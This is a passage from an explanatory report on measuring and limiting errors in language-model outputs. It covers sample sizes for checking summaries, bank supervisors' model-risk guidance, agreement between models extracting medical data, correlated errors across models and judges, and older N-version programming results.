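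The people doing the comparison also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of the faulty summaries, finding none in a sample of 300 suggests that fewer than 1.25% of summaries are faulty, rather than fewer than 1%. Only 1% of NatWest's calls last more than an hour, so a random sample of 300 would include about three of them. AutoSumm summarises an overlong transcript in parts and merges the results, which gives it more chances to make errors. A bank that worries about long calls should sample them separately.

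The sample can use drafts, to measure how often the model makes errors, or saved summaries, to measure how many errors remain in the records. Comparing both versions for the same 300 calls also gives the advisers' catch rate, without planting any errors. If 15 drafts are faulty and the advisers corrected six of them, the catch rate is about 40%, although 15 cases are too few for a precise figure.

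### When the model changes

The calculation is valid only if future summaries come from the same process as the sample. A new model, a new prompt or a different kind of call changes that process, so the 95% no longer applies. The old result is still some reason to expect similar quality, but an upgrade can make a model worse, as GPT-5.1's score on Google DeepMind's test showed.

Suppliers also retire models on their own timetable. Gupta and colleagues list three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI was due to withdraw between September 2024 and February 2025. A bank that used each in turn would have needed three samples of 300 in about six months to keep its guarantee up to date.

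NatWest plans each change in four stages. The team first runs the new model on past conversations, then runs it alongside the old one on live calls, while advisers see only the old model's summaries. After that, the new model takes over a growing share of the calls, and finally all of them. The team also tracks versions of the prompt and can return to the previous model if something goes wrong. The procedure is sensible, but Gupta and colleagues publish no error rates for the models before and after a change, so a reader can't tell how well it works.

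They also watch for changes in what customers talk about. They used software to sort 600,000 sentences from two months of calls into 77 groups by topic. Each day AutoSumm compares the spread of topics in new calls with that baseline, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The statistic rose from 0.027 in the first half of December to 0.046 in the second half, when talk of holiday plans and other personal matters was up by 15.1% and talk of loans and property finance was down by 6.5%. By late January it had fallen to 0.017. This kind of warning detects changes in the calls, but the bank would need a fresh sample to find out whether the summaries have become less accurate.

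### EY's proposed limits

Few companies publish the error rate they would accept. EY did so in January 2026, in a paper on its own use of language models. Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, in *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, recommend that every factual statement should link to an authoritative source. If there is none, the system should decline to answer and pass the case to a person. They suggest different limits for EY's three lines of work. The last column here applies the sampling rule to each limit:

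| Work | Unsupported claims allowed | Other conditions | Clean outputs needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Fewer than 1 per 1,000 outputs | 98% of outputs show their sources; corrections within 24 hours | About 3,000 |
| Tax | Up to 5 per 1,000 | A person reviews every flagged output within 12 hours | About 600 |
| Consulting | Up to 10 per 1,000 | 90% of outputs show their sources | About 300 |

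Shoeibi and colleagues call these numbers hypothetical and don't explain how a team would show that it had met them. If each output takes 15 minutes to check, testing against the audit limit would take 750 hours for each version of each system.

Shoeibi and colleagues also set out a timetable. Within 30 days, systems should show sources for every factual answer and be able to decline to answer or give a confidence score. Within 90 days, high-stakes uses should draw on source documents with tracked versions, and automatic checks should screen the output. Within a year, there should be continuous evaluation, incident reports and independent reviews. They accept that human checking does not scale to a large company, so they want people to review mainly the outputs that automatic checks flag. The result therefore depends on how many errors those checks miss.

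All of this is a plan, and Shoeibi and colleagues report no error rates from EY's systems before or after adopting any of it. EY's withdrawn report on loyalty schemes doesn't show whether the plan works either, because EY published that report before the plan.

Some of the paper's own references do not meet its rule on sources. For a claim about using databases of known facts to guide a model's output, it cites "The Extended Paley-Wiener Theorem over the Hardy-Sobolev Spaces", a work of pure mathematics. For a definition of a formal grammar, it cites a position paper on federated learning, a way of training models on data held in different places. The reference list also gives the European Union's AI Act the number 2024/1234 instead of 2024/1689. The mismatched sources could come from a numbering slip during editing, and nothing shows that AI caused them, but they do not support the claims.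 EY did not manage to apply the rule to 55 references, so it will be hard to apply to thousands of outputs.

### What bank supervisors require

Banks have long had to manage *model risk*, the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. In April 2026 three American agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as a credit score. The agencies left out generative AI because it is new and changing quickly. Even for the models the guidance covers, they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They said they would soon ask for comments on how banks use AI.

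The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that language models that banks use remain subject to the risk management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general.

On 4 November the OCC went further and issued a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. The announcement, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the Trump administration's new name for artificial intelligence. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, depending mainly on how much harm an error could do and how freely the system acts. The lowest level is for tools that people fully control and that have no access to sensitive data. A system like AutoSumm would probably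 rank higher, because its transcripts contain details of customers' finances and sometimes their illnesses.

The OCC also wants examiners to consider whether human review is genuine. Reviewers may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject what the system produces, and Greenberg Traurig notes that approving outputs in high volume may undermine the review.

According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the OCC warned that a person who just clicks "approve" does not provide real oversight. This is a supervisor's judgement, not an experimental result, though the trial with Pakistani doctors suggests the same thing. An examiner who applied it to AutoSumm could reasonably ask what share of errors the advisers catch, which the 89% figure does not measure.

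Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, under the framework, testing a system once may not be enough if model updates, new prompts or a supplier's alterations change its behaviour. The sampling calculation leads to the same conclusion, but the OCC does not prescribe a sample size or a maximum error rate.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in *SS1/23* (2023): identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. They apply to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, including large ones such as NatWest. Unlike the American guidance, *SS1/23* counts a system as a model even if its output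 is qualitative, so a bank might have to treat a summariser as one.

The PRA wrote the principles without reference to any one technology, but Financial Institutions News reports that it deliberately included factors relevant to AI. In October 2025 the PRA discussed with 21 firms how to apply the principles to AI (PRA, 2025). The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) made minor amendments in April 2026 that extended the principles to banks' stress-test models. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, describes the principles as a current expectation that the PRA can enforce, and lists no new rules specific to AI. A British bank therefore has a stronger duty than an American one to get independent validation of a summariser that it classes as a model, but it must decide for itself how many summaries the validator should read.

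## Two models extract the same data from medical studies

A validator who can't read every summary can give the same work to a second model and read only the items on which the two models differ. How safe this is depends on how often the models are wrong when they agree, and measuring that requires correct answers to compare with. Reviews of medical research supply such answers because people already extract the data by hand, often twice.

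### Two readers and a referee

A *systematic review* gathers the studies on a medical question and combines their results. Somebody reads each study and copies details such as the number of patients, the dose and the number of deaths into a form. A wrong number can end up in the advice doctors follow.

Cochrane, an organisation that sets standards for these reviews, requires at least two people to independently extract each study's outcomes and to decide beforehand how they will resolve disagreements. The aim is to reduce mistakes and the influence of one person's biases. For details such as a study's design, Cochrane calls double extraction "highly desirable" but does not require it. Reviewers who follow the methods of JBI, another organisation in the field, settle disagreements by consensus or let a third reviewer decide.

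This works well if two people working separately rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each gets one value in ten wrong and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will then be wrong on about one value in a hundred, and will write down the same wrong value even less often. Resolving the values that differ would remove nearly all the errors.

Two models can fill in the form instead. Their answers to an item are *concordant* if they agree and *discordant* if they don't. Comparing forms is easier than comparing the two loan summaries because both models have to answer the same questions, so a reader can see when one model misses a figure that the other finds.

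The form that people filled in then serves as the reference answer, though it may contain errors. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 201 reviews of adverse events that found at least one extraction error in 85.1% of them. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (2026) cites error rates of 15% to over 40% for people who extract data alone, and notes that double extraction reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

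### Twenty-one errors in 342 agreements

In *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, Khan and colleagues (2025) made the first clear measurement of how reliable answers are when two models agree. They asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of early 2024, to extract 23 items from each of 22 publications about prostate cancer trials. They used five of the publications to refine their instructions and tested the models on the other 17, which gave 391 answers per model.

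The models gave the same answer on 342 items (87%), and 94% of these answers were right. On the other 49, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 50%, so disagreement was a strong sign that an answer might be wrong. About 25 of Claude's roughly 45 errors were among these 49 items. Checking its answers to those items, an eighth of the total, would find more than half of its errors, whereas 49 answers picked at random would contain five or six.

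But 6% of 342 is about 21 items on which both models gave the same wrong answer. Across all 391 items, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on 11% and Claude on 10%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about four items (11% × 10% × 391). Models share mistakes, partly because they learn from similar text, so a second model adds less protection than its accuracy suggests.

The error rate among agreed answers was also much lower, about 1%, on the five publications the team had used to refine its instructions. A company that measures agreement on the documents it used to set up its system will probably get too good a result.

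### After the models criticise each other

Khan and colleagues then showed each model the other's answers on the 49 disputed items and asked it to check them against the publications. The models then agreed on 25 of the items, and 76% of those answers were right.

| | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agreed at once | 342 | about 321 | about 21 |
| Models agreed after criticism | 25 | 19 | 6 |
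| Models still disagreed | 24 | – | – |

A person who checks only the 24 answers still in dispute misses about 27 wrong ones, or 7% of the answers she accepts. Without the criticism, she would have checked 49 answers and missed 21 errors. The criticism saves her 25 checks but lets about six more errors through. That may be acceptable for a rough overview of the research, but hardly for a table of doses.

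The rise to 76% also makes the criticism look more effective than it was, because the models probably settled the easier disputes. On the 24 that remained, GPT-4 Turbo was right 18% of the time and Claude 45%. Over all 49 items, both models improved slightly, Claude from about 25 right answers to about 30 and GPT-4 Turbo from about 20 to 23. If at most one of two conflicting answers can be right, both models were wrong on at least about nine of the remaining 24. The reader therefore has to go back to the publication, because picking the more convincing answer would often give her a wrong one.

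An agreement reached after criticism is weaker evidence than one reached independently, because one model may simply have adopted the other's answer. Answers agreed on after criticism were wrong four times as often as those agreed on independently (24% against 6%). A system that uses this method should record which agreements followed criticism, so that a person can check them too.

### 365 fields or 339?

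In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used eight studies of children and adolescents who had a second operation on a torn knee ligament. The models filled in 48 fields per study, for a total of 384 fields each. GPT-5.2 took 27 minutes and Gemini took 36, and together they cost $3.22.

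A trainee surgeon graded every answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. A partly correct answer might give the right average age but leave out the range. The two models' grades combined like this:

| Grades | Fields |
|---|---|
| Both fully correct | 315 |
| One fully correct, the other not | 24 |
| Both partly correct | 28 |
| Both incorrect | 15 |
| One partly correct, the other incorrect | 2 |
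| Total | 384 |

According to the abstract, at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields, or 95.1%. That figure is wrong. The paper's table gives 315 + 24 = 339 fields, or 88.3%, and the results by topic also add up to 339. The results for individual studies, which range from 72.9% to 95.8%, also rule out 95.1%. Every study has 48 fields, so even if seven of the eight studies were at the top of that range and one at the bottom, the average would be only 93.0%. Counting partly correct answers as successes doesn't explain the 365 either, because it gives 369. The copy of the article in the US National Library of Medicine's archive has no correction notice.

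A user would not reach even 88.3% without further work, because in 24 of the 339 fields only one model was fully correct and someone has to find out which.

The table can't show how many errors a comparison of the two models would have missed, because answers with the same grade can differ. If a study had 14 patients and the models reported 12 and 15, both would be incorrect, but a reader would notice the conflict. In 45 fields, neither model was fully correct, and in 43 of those the two models received the same grade. Comparing their answers would have flagged only two of the 45 fields if the models gave identical answers in all 43, and all 45 if their answers always differed.

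Vivekanantha and colleagues report that the models gave the same fully or partly correct response in 342 fields. Of these responses, 315 were fully correct, so the other 27 would be incomplete answers that comparing the two models could not detect. But 342 is only one less than the number of fields in which both models were correct or both were partly correct, so the team may have counted matching grades instead of matching answers.

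They regard most of the partly correct answers as minor errors, since a person can easily look up a missing range. But the person must first know that it is missing, and comparing the two models' answers won't show this if both leave out the same range. The problems were also concentrated in a few documents, with 19 of the 45 fields coming from two of the eight studies.

All the grades came from one person, who had also verified the reference answers and knew which answers came from the models. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026), two people graded each answer independently and a third settled disagreements. For clinical trial results extracted by three 2024 models, the first two graders agreed 76% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, on whether an answer contained an error. A second grader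 could therefore have changed the knee surgery figures by more than a few fields.

### Four models on 91 papers

Sanlier and colleagues ran the largest of these studies that has a reference answer for every item. Four models, from Google, Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, all extracted 22 items from each of 91 papers on the use of AI to analyse brain scans. The researchers excluded eight of the 2,002 items because all four models answered "not reported". For the rest, they checked whether the models' most common answer matched the reference after some tidying of abbreviations and number formats, and separately whether it meant the same thing.

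| Models that gave the same answer | Items | Matches the reference exactly | Has the same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| Three | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Two, with the others each different | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |

When all four models agreed, their answer was usually right, but 43 of the 910 unanimous answers were wrong in meaning. Also accepting answers on which only three models agreed would add 330 items and about 90 errors, raising the error rate among accepted answers from 4.7% to 10.7%.

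Unanimous answers were much less reliable on more complex items. The team had sorted the 22 items by complexity before testing. Unanimous answers matched the reference exactly in 96.6% of cases for simple items, 73.2% for medium ones and 38.1% for complex ones, which require judgement about a study's methods. The real decline is smaller, because these percentages count differences in wording as errors. Even if all 43 real errors were on medium items, 88% of the unanimous answers on those items would be right in meaning. The percentage for complex items is based on only 21 unanimous answers.

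Sanlier and colleagues estimate that human effort would fall by 59% if reviewers accepted unanimous answers, quickly checked those that three models gave and fully reviewed the rest. They assumed, without timing anyone, that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review. A more cautious rule accepts only unanimous answers on simple items, which covers 26% of all items, and at most 3.4% of those answers are wrong.

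Agreement between two models can also be almost worthless as a sign that an answer is right. In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026), two models read clinical notes about patients with a rare neurological disorder and answered yes or no to questions about symptoms. They agreed on 96.6% of more than 60,000 answers. For diarrhoea, the researchers compared a small set of answers with experts' labels. When both models said no, they were right in 113 of 134 cases, but when both said yes, they were right in only 23 of 44. A hospital that accepted every double yes in this set would have had a list of diarrhoea cases that was nearly half wrong. Overall, the agreed answers were right 76% of the time, and the split votes came out right in 8 of 11 cases, or 73%, though eleven cases are too few to compare the two rates reliably.

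### "M1" and "primary motor cortex"

How often two models agree depends on what counts as the same answer. In *From API to Action*, Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026) had four models describe 67 trials of electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Pairs of models gave identical text for the targeted brain area only 48.6% of the time. Much of the disagreement was in wording. For example, one model wrote "M1" and another wrote "primary motor cortex", which are names for the same area. When the team counted such names as the same answer, agreement rose to 97.0%.

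A filter that compares text letter by letter would therefore send about half of these items to a person unnecessarily. Khan and colleagues avoided this by having people compare the models' answers, but that takes the labour the filter was meant to save. Software that compares meanings takes less labour, but it can miss a single changed word, as semantic entropy did on the financial summaries.

The same study contains an error that comparing the models' answers could not reveal. One trial combined stimulation through the scalp with electrodes implanted deep in the brain. All four models classified the trial as non-invasive, and each supported its answer by quoting the sentence that mentions the implants. It was the only invasive trial of the 67, so the models' average accuracy on this question was still 96.6%.

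### Checking some of the answers that match

A company without a second model can run the same one several times and compare the answers, which often differ. When Oami and colleagues had models extract trial results in three separate sessions, the answers were consistent only 45% to 66% of the time. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) tested whether differences between runs are a useful warning of errors. Seven models each judged five times whether ten papers on lab-grown brain tissue met 23 reporting criteria. When all five runs agreed, the answer matched the human reviewers' answer in 93.2% of cases. When one run differed, the majority answer matched in 65.0% of cases, and when two differed, it matched in 55.2%.

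Taking a majority vote across different models worked better than running one model repeatedly. The majority answer from five runs of one model matched the reviewers' answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for three different models and 93.3% for five. These results exclude the 20.9% of judgements on which the two human reviewers disagreed, which were presumably harder.

Sometimes the reference is wrong, as it was for many of the disputed news summaries. In another of their tests, Romanov and colleagues noticed that almost all the models differed from the reference data in the same places. The reference data contained several errors, including a wrong conversion factor and an incorrect temperature. Some of the 21 shared errors in the prostate cancer test could also be mistakes in the reference.

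Other disagreements may be differences of interpretation. *OpenExtract* (2026) compares three models with two researchers on 150 data points. Many of the questions had no single right answer. The researchers agreed with each other much more than with the models, partly because they had discussed how to interpret the questions and could not fit all of that discussion into the models' instructions. The models also agreed more with each other than with the researchers. If a company's experts have settled on a reading of an ambiguous term, two models that have not been told about it can agree on a different one.

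Disagreement between models is therefore useful for finding answers to check, but agreement does not guarantee that an answer is correct. The error rate among agreed answers ranged from about 5% to 24% in these tests, depending on the questions. A company has no reference answers for measuring the error rate on its own documents, so people have to read a random sample of the agreed answers as well as the disputed ones. With an error rate of 6%, as in the prostate cancer test, a sample of 50 agreed answers would contain three errors on average and has about a 95% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.94^50). Finding an error would show the company that agreement is not enough for this kind of document, but about 18 of the 21 errors would still be among the 292 answers that nobody had read.

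## Why different models make the same mistakes

The case for asking several models rests on an old argument about juries. Suppose three readers check a yes-or-no claim, such as whether the loan agreement allows a dividend, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right in 72.9% of cases (0.9³) and exactly two in another 24.3% (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. With five such readers, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that the voters are independent and each is right more often than not.

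Language models do not meet the first condition. In the prostate cancer test, for example, the two models gave the same wrong answer about five times as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that different models make on the same items more often than they would by chance.

### Two readers with a shared blind spot

Take two readers who are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on about 10 of the claims. Suppose that they are both wrong on 60 instead:

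| | Unrelated mistakes | 60 shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| They disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Agreed answers that are right | 810 of 820 (98.8%) | 860 of 920 (93.5%) |

The agreed answers are now wrong more than five times as often, and the readers disagree less often, so there are fewer warnings. A person who settles every disagreement correctly would remove 90 of the first reader's 100 mistakes if the errors were unrelated, but only 40 if the readers share 60. A manager who chose the pair that disagrees less often would get the one that shares more mistakes.

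Adding a third reader and taking the majority answer may not help. Suppose each pair of readers is wrong together on 60 of 1,000 claims. If all three are wrong on the same 60, the majority is wrong on those 60 and right 94% of the time. But if all three are wrong together on only 20, and each pair is wrong on another 40 that the third reader gets right, the majority is wrong on 140 claims (20 + 3 × 40). It is then right 86% of the time, which is worse than any of the readers alone.

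Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer. When the question asks for a figure or a date, they agree only if they make the same mistake, so it matters how often models pick the same wrong answer.

### Sixty per cent of joint errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For each pair of models, it counted how often they chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

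| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random choice among wrong options | 33% | 13% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four. Models can easily exceed the random rate, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

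In their third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions in 1,800 pairings. The researchers rated 450 of the pairings themselves and compared how far each model's ratings differed from their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

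Models make some of the same mistakes because they share a company or a base architecture. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a much larger effect there, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer 13.5 points more often than two average ones. Buying from two vendors is therefore a weak safeguard if both sell accurate models.

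Two models can also make the same mistakes for no visible reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those questions they chose the same option 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A company that paid for both would have got almost the same mistakes from each.

### A judge that shares the errors it marks

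Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. On Helm, every judge they tried overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. An invented example shows why. A judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and grades two models, one weaker than itself and one stronger.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge is right | 56 | 78 |
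| Right, but the judge is wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Same wrong answer as the judge | 10 | 5 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 66 | 83 |

The judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own answer. The weaker model gains ten points from mistakes it shares with the judge and loses only four. The stronger model loses 12 points on questions that it answered correctly and the judge got wrong. The measured gap between the models is 17 points instead of the true 30, so a company choosing between them might decide that the better one isn't worth its price. In some cases, the judges gave especially inflated scores to models from their own developer.

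These judges answered from their own knowledge. A judge given the source document may make fewer mistakes, but it will still pass a false claim if it misreads the clause the same way as the model that wrote the summary. Kim and colleagues recommend checking scores against true answers separately for each combination of judge and model.

### What ten copies are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much independent information a group of correlated readers provides. Write each reader's error as a number, 1 for wrong and 0 for right. Let σ² be the variance of each reader's errors and ρ the correlation between any two readers. The average of *N* readers' errors then has the variance

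*(Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N*

For *M* independent readers, the variance would be σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of readers:

*M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

*N* readers are equivalent to *N* independent readers when ρ = 0, and to only one when ρ = 1. As *N* grows, *M* approaches 1/ρ, so if the correlation is 0.5, even a thousand readers are equivalent to no more than two independent ones. The two readers with 60 shared mistakes have a correlation of (0.06 − 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.3 independent readers.

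*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Ten copies bet against one another in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes them equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. This number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 in markets of five to forty copies. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%). Mixing different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which would make ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. The study is about forecasting, but its questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may make errors unusually similar.

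In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each give probabilities for 568 forecasting questions from the website Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three work like a single forecaster with some noise.

That conclusion is too strong because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and all three models face the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters independently pick random probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen half the time. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated. The models probably do share errors, but a correlation of 0.8 on this measure does not establish that.

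*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A checker makes much the same judgement about a claim. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority label from 100 people. The models' mistakes overlapped so much that the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if their mistakes had been unrelated. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

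The newest models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Taking the majority vote raised accuracy to 93.3%, whereas three independent judges with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, which was below the models' average of 71%.

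A higher effective number doesn't always make the majority more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones whose errors were largely unrelated to theirs. This doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone had reached 93.3%, because weaker models make more mistakes as well as different ones. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulated job market. Employers hired the best candidates when each used a recent model from a different company, although those models shared more errors than models chosen at random.

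Correlated votes can also mislead a company that is comparing two summarising products. If ten judge models each compare the products on 100 documents, the company has 1,000 votes but has still tested the products on only 100 documents. Hossain and colleagues ran many such comparisons with known answers. They found a statistically significant winner in 79% of them when they counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair of answers once.

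### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Readers can make the same mistakes even if they have only the questions in common. Suppose one claim in six is hard, each reader independently gets a hard claim wrong 60% of the time, and no reader gets the other claims wrong. Each reader is then wrong on 10% of claims (1/6 × 60%), and two readers are both wrong on 6% (1/6 × 60% × 60%). These figures match those in the table of shared mistakes.

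In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to the results of Kim and colleagues, a study Garg also worked on. They reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from exam research that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, then uses both to predict how likely the model is to get the question right. Any agreement between models beyond that prediction counts as excess. On Helm, most of the excess disappeared once the prediction included difficulty, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

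This doesn't prove that the Helm models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 40 prediction programs of one type, all trained on the same income data. The programs seemed to have no excess agreement when they were analysed alone. It appeared only when the team added programs of other types, which failed on different cases. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so the analyst has to decide beforehand what the baseline should include.

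The question is still open for Helm. Among the Hugging Face models, which are more varied, some excess agreement remained after the adjustment. It was associated with who had built the models, not with how accurate they were or which subjects they were good at.

Two of the other studies measured difficulty without relying on the models they were testing. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people who had labelled each item. This explained only 7% of the gap between the models' majority and an independent majority, or 14% with a finer grouping. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of small models to adjust for difficulty among the leading ones. The average correlation barely changed on the first dataset (0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety data. Both measures are imperfect, because a question that is easy for people or hard for small models may not be equally easy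 or hard for a leading model. Still, the results make it unlikely that difficulty explains most of the overlap.

Nobody has established why different models make the same mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, including its human misconceptions, and use similar methods afterwards. Begin and colleagues blame *preference optimisation*, the training stage that steers a model towards answers people like. In a family of open models called Tulu 3, this stage raised the correlation between copies of one model from 0.56 to 0.80. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a related technique, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The results may be compatible, since Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model and Hossain and colleagues mainly compared different models. This kind of training could make a model more repetitive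 without making it more like other developers' models.

The cause of a shared mistake affects how the treasurer with two loan summaries should deal with it, but not the risk that an answer both models give is wrong. If a clause is badly drafted, a third model will probably misread it too, and she should ask the bank what it means. If the models share a tendency from training, a differently built model or a person might catch the mistake.

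### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority's output is treated as correct. A common variant runs two programs and triggers a safe response whenever they disagree. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Some engineers also proposed testing safety software without working out the correct outputs, by running two versions on many inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed.

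Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

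Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities, so the faults did not come from one university's teaching.

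They considered that some parts of the problem might just be harder than others. But they argued that, for their test of independence, it "does not matter why programs fail on the same input", only that they do. The reason for a shared mistake also doesn't matter to anyone who relies on two models agreeing.

Their figures also show that a second program still helped. On average, a program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a pair failed together on about 13, compared with fewer than one expected if failures were independent. Requiring two programs to agree therefore cut undetected failures by a factor of at least 50, rather than the nearly 2,000 expected under independence. Knight and Leveson warned that calculations assuming independence overstate the method's reliability. They did not reject the method, and they cautioned that their result, from short programs for a single problem,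 might not apply to others.

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with N-version programming again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions. If one model writes them all, the versions may well share more faults than the students' programs did.

### Accuracy without an answer key

A company that compares several models usually wants to know which to trust, but it has no correct answers to score them against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for doctors' records, where observers may note different things about the same patient and nobody knows the truth. Its method estimates each observer's error rate from the observers' answers alone.

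A simplified version shows how this is possible. Assume that readers answer yes-or-no questions, are right more often than not, and make unrelated mistakes that are equally likely in both directions. Two readers with accuracies *a* and *b* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)*

which is the same as

*2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)*

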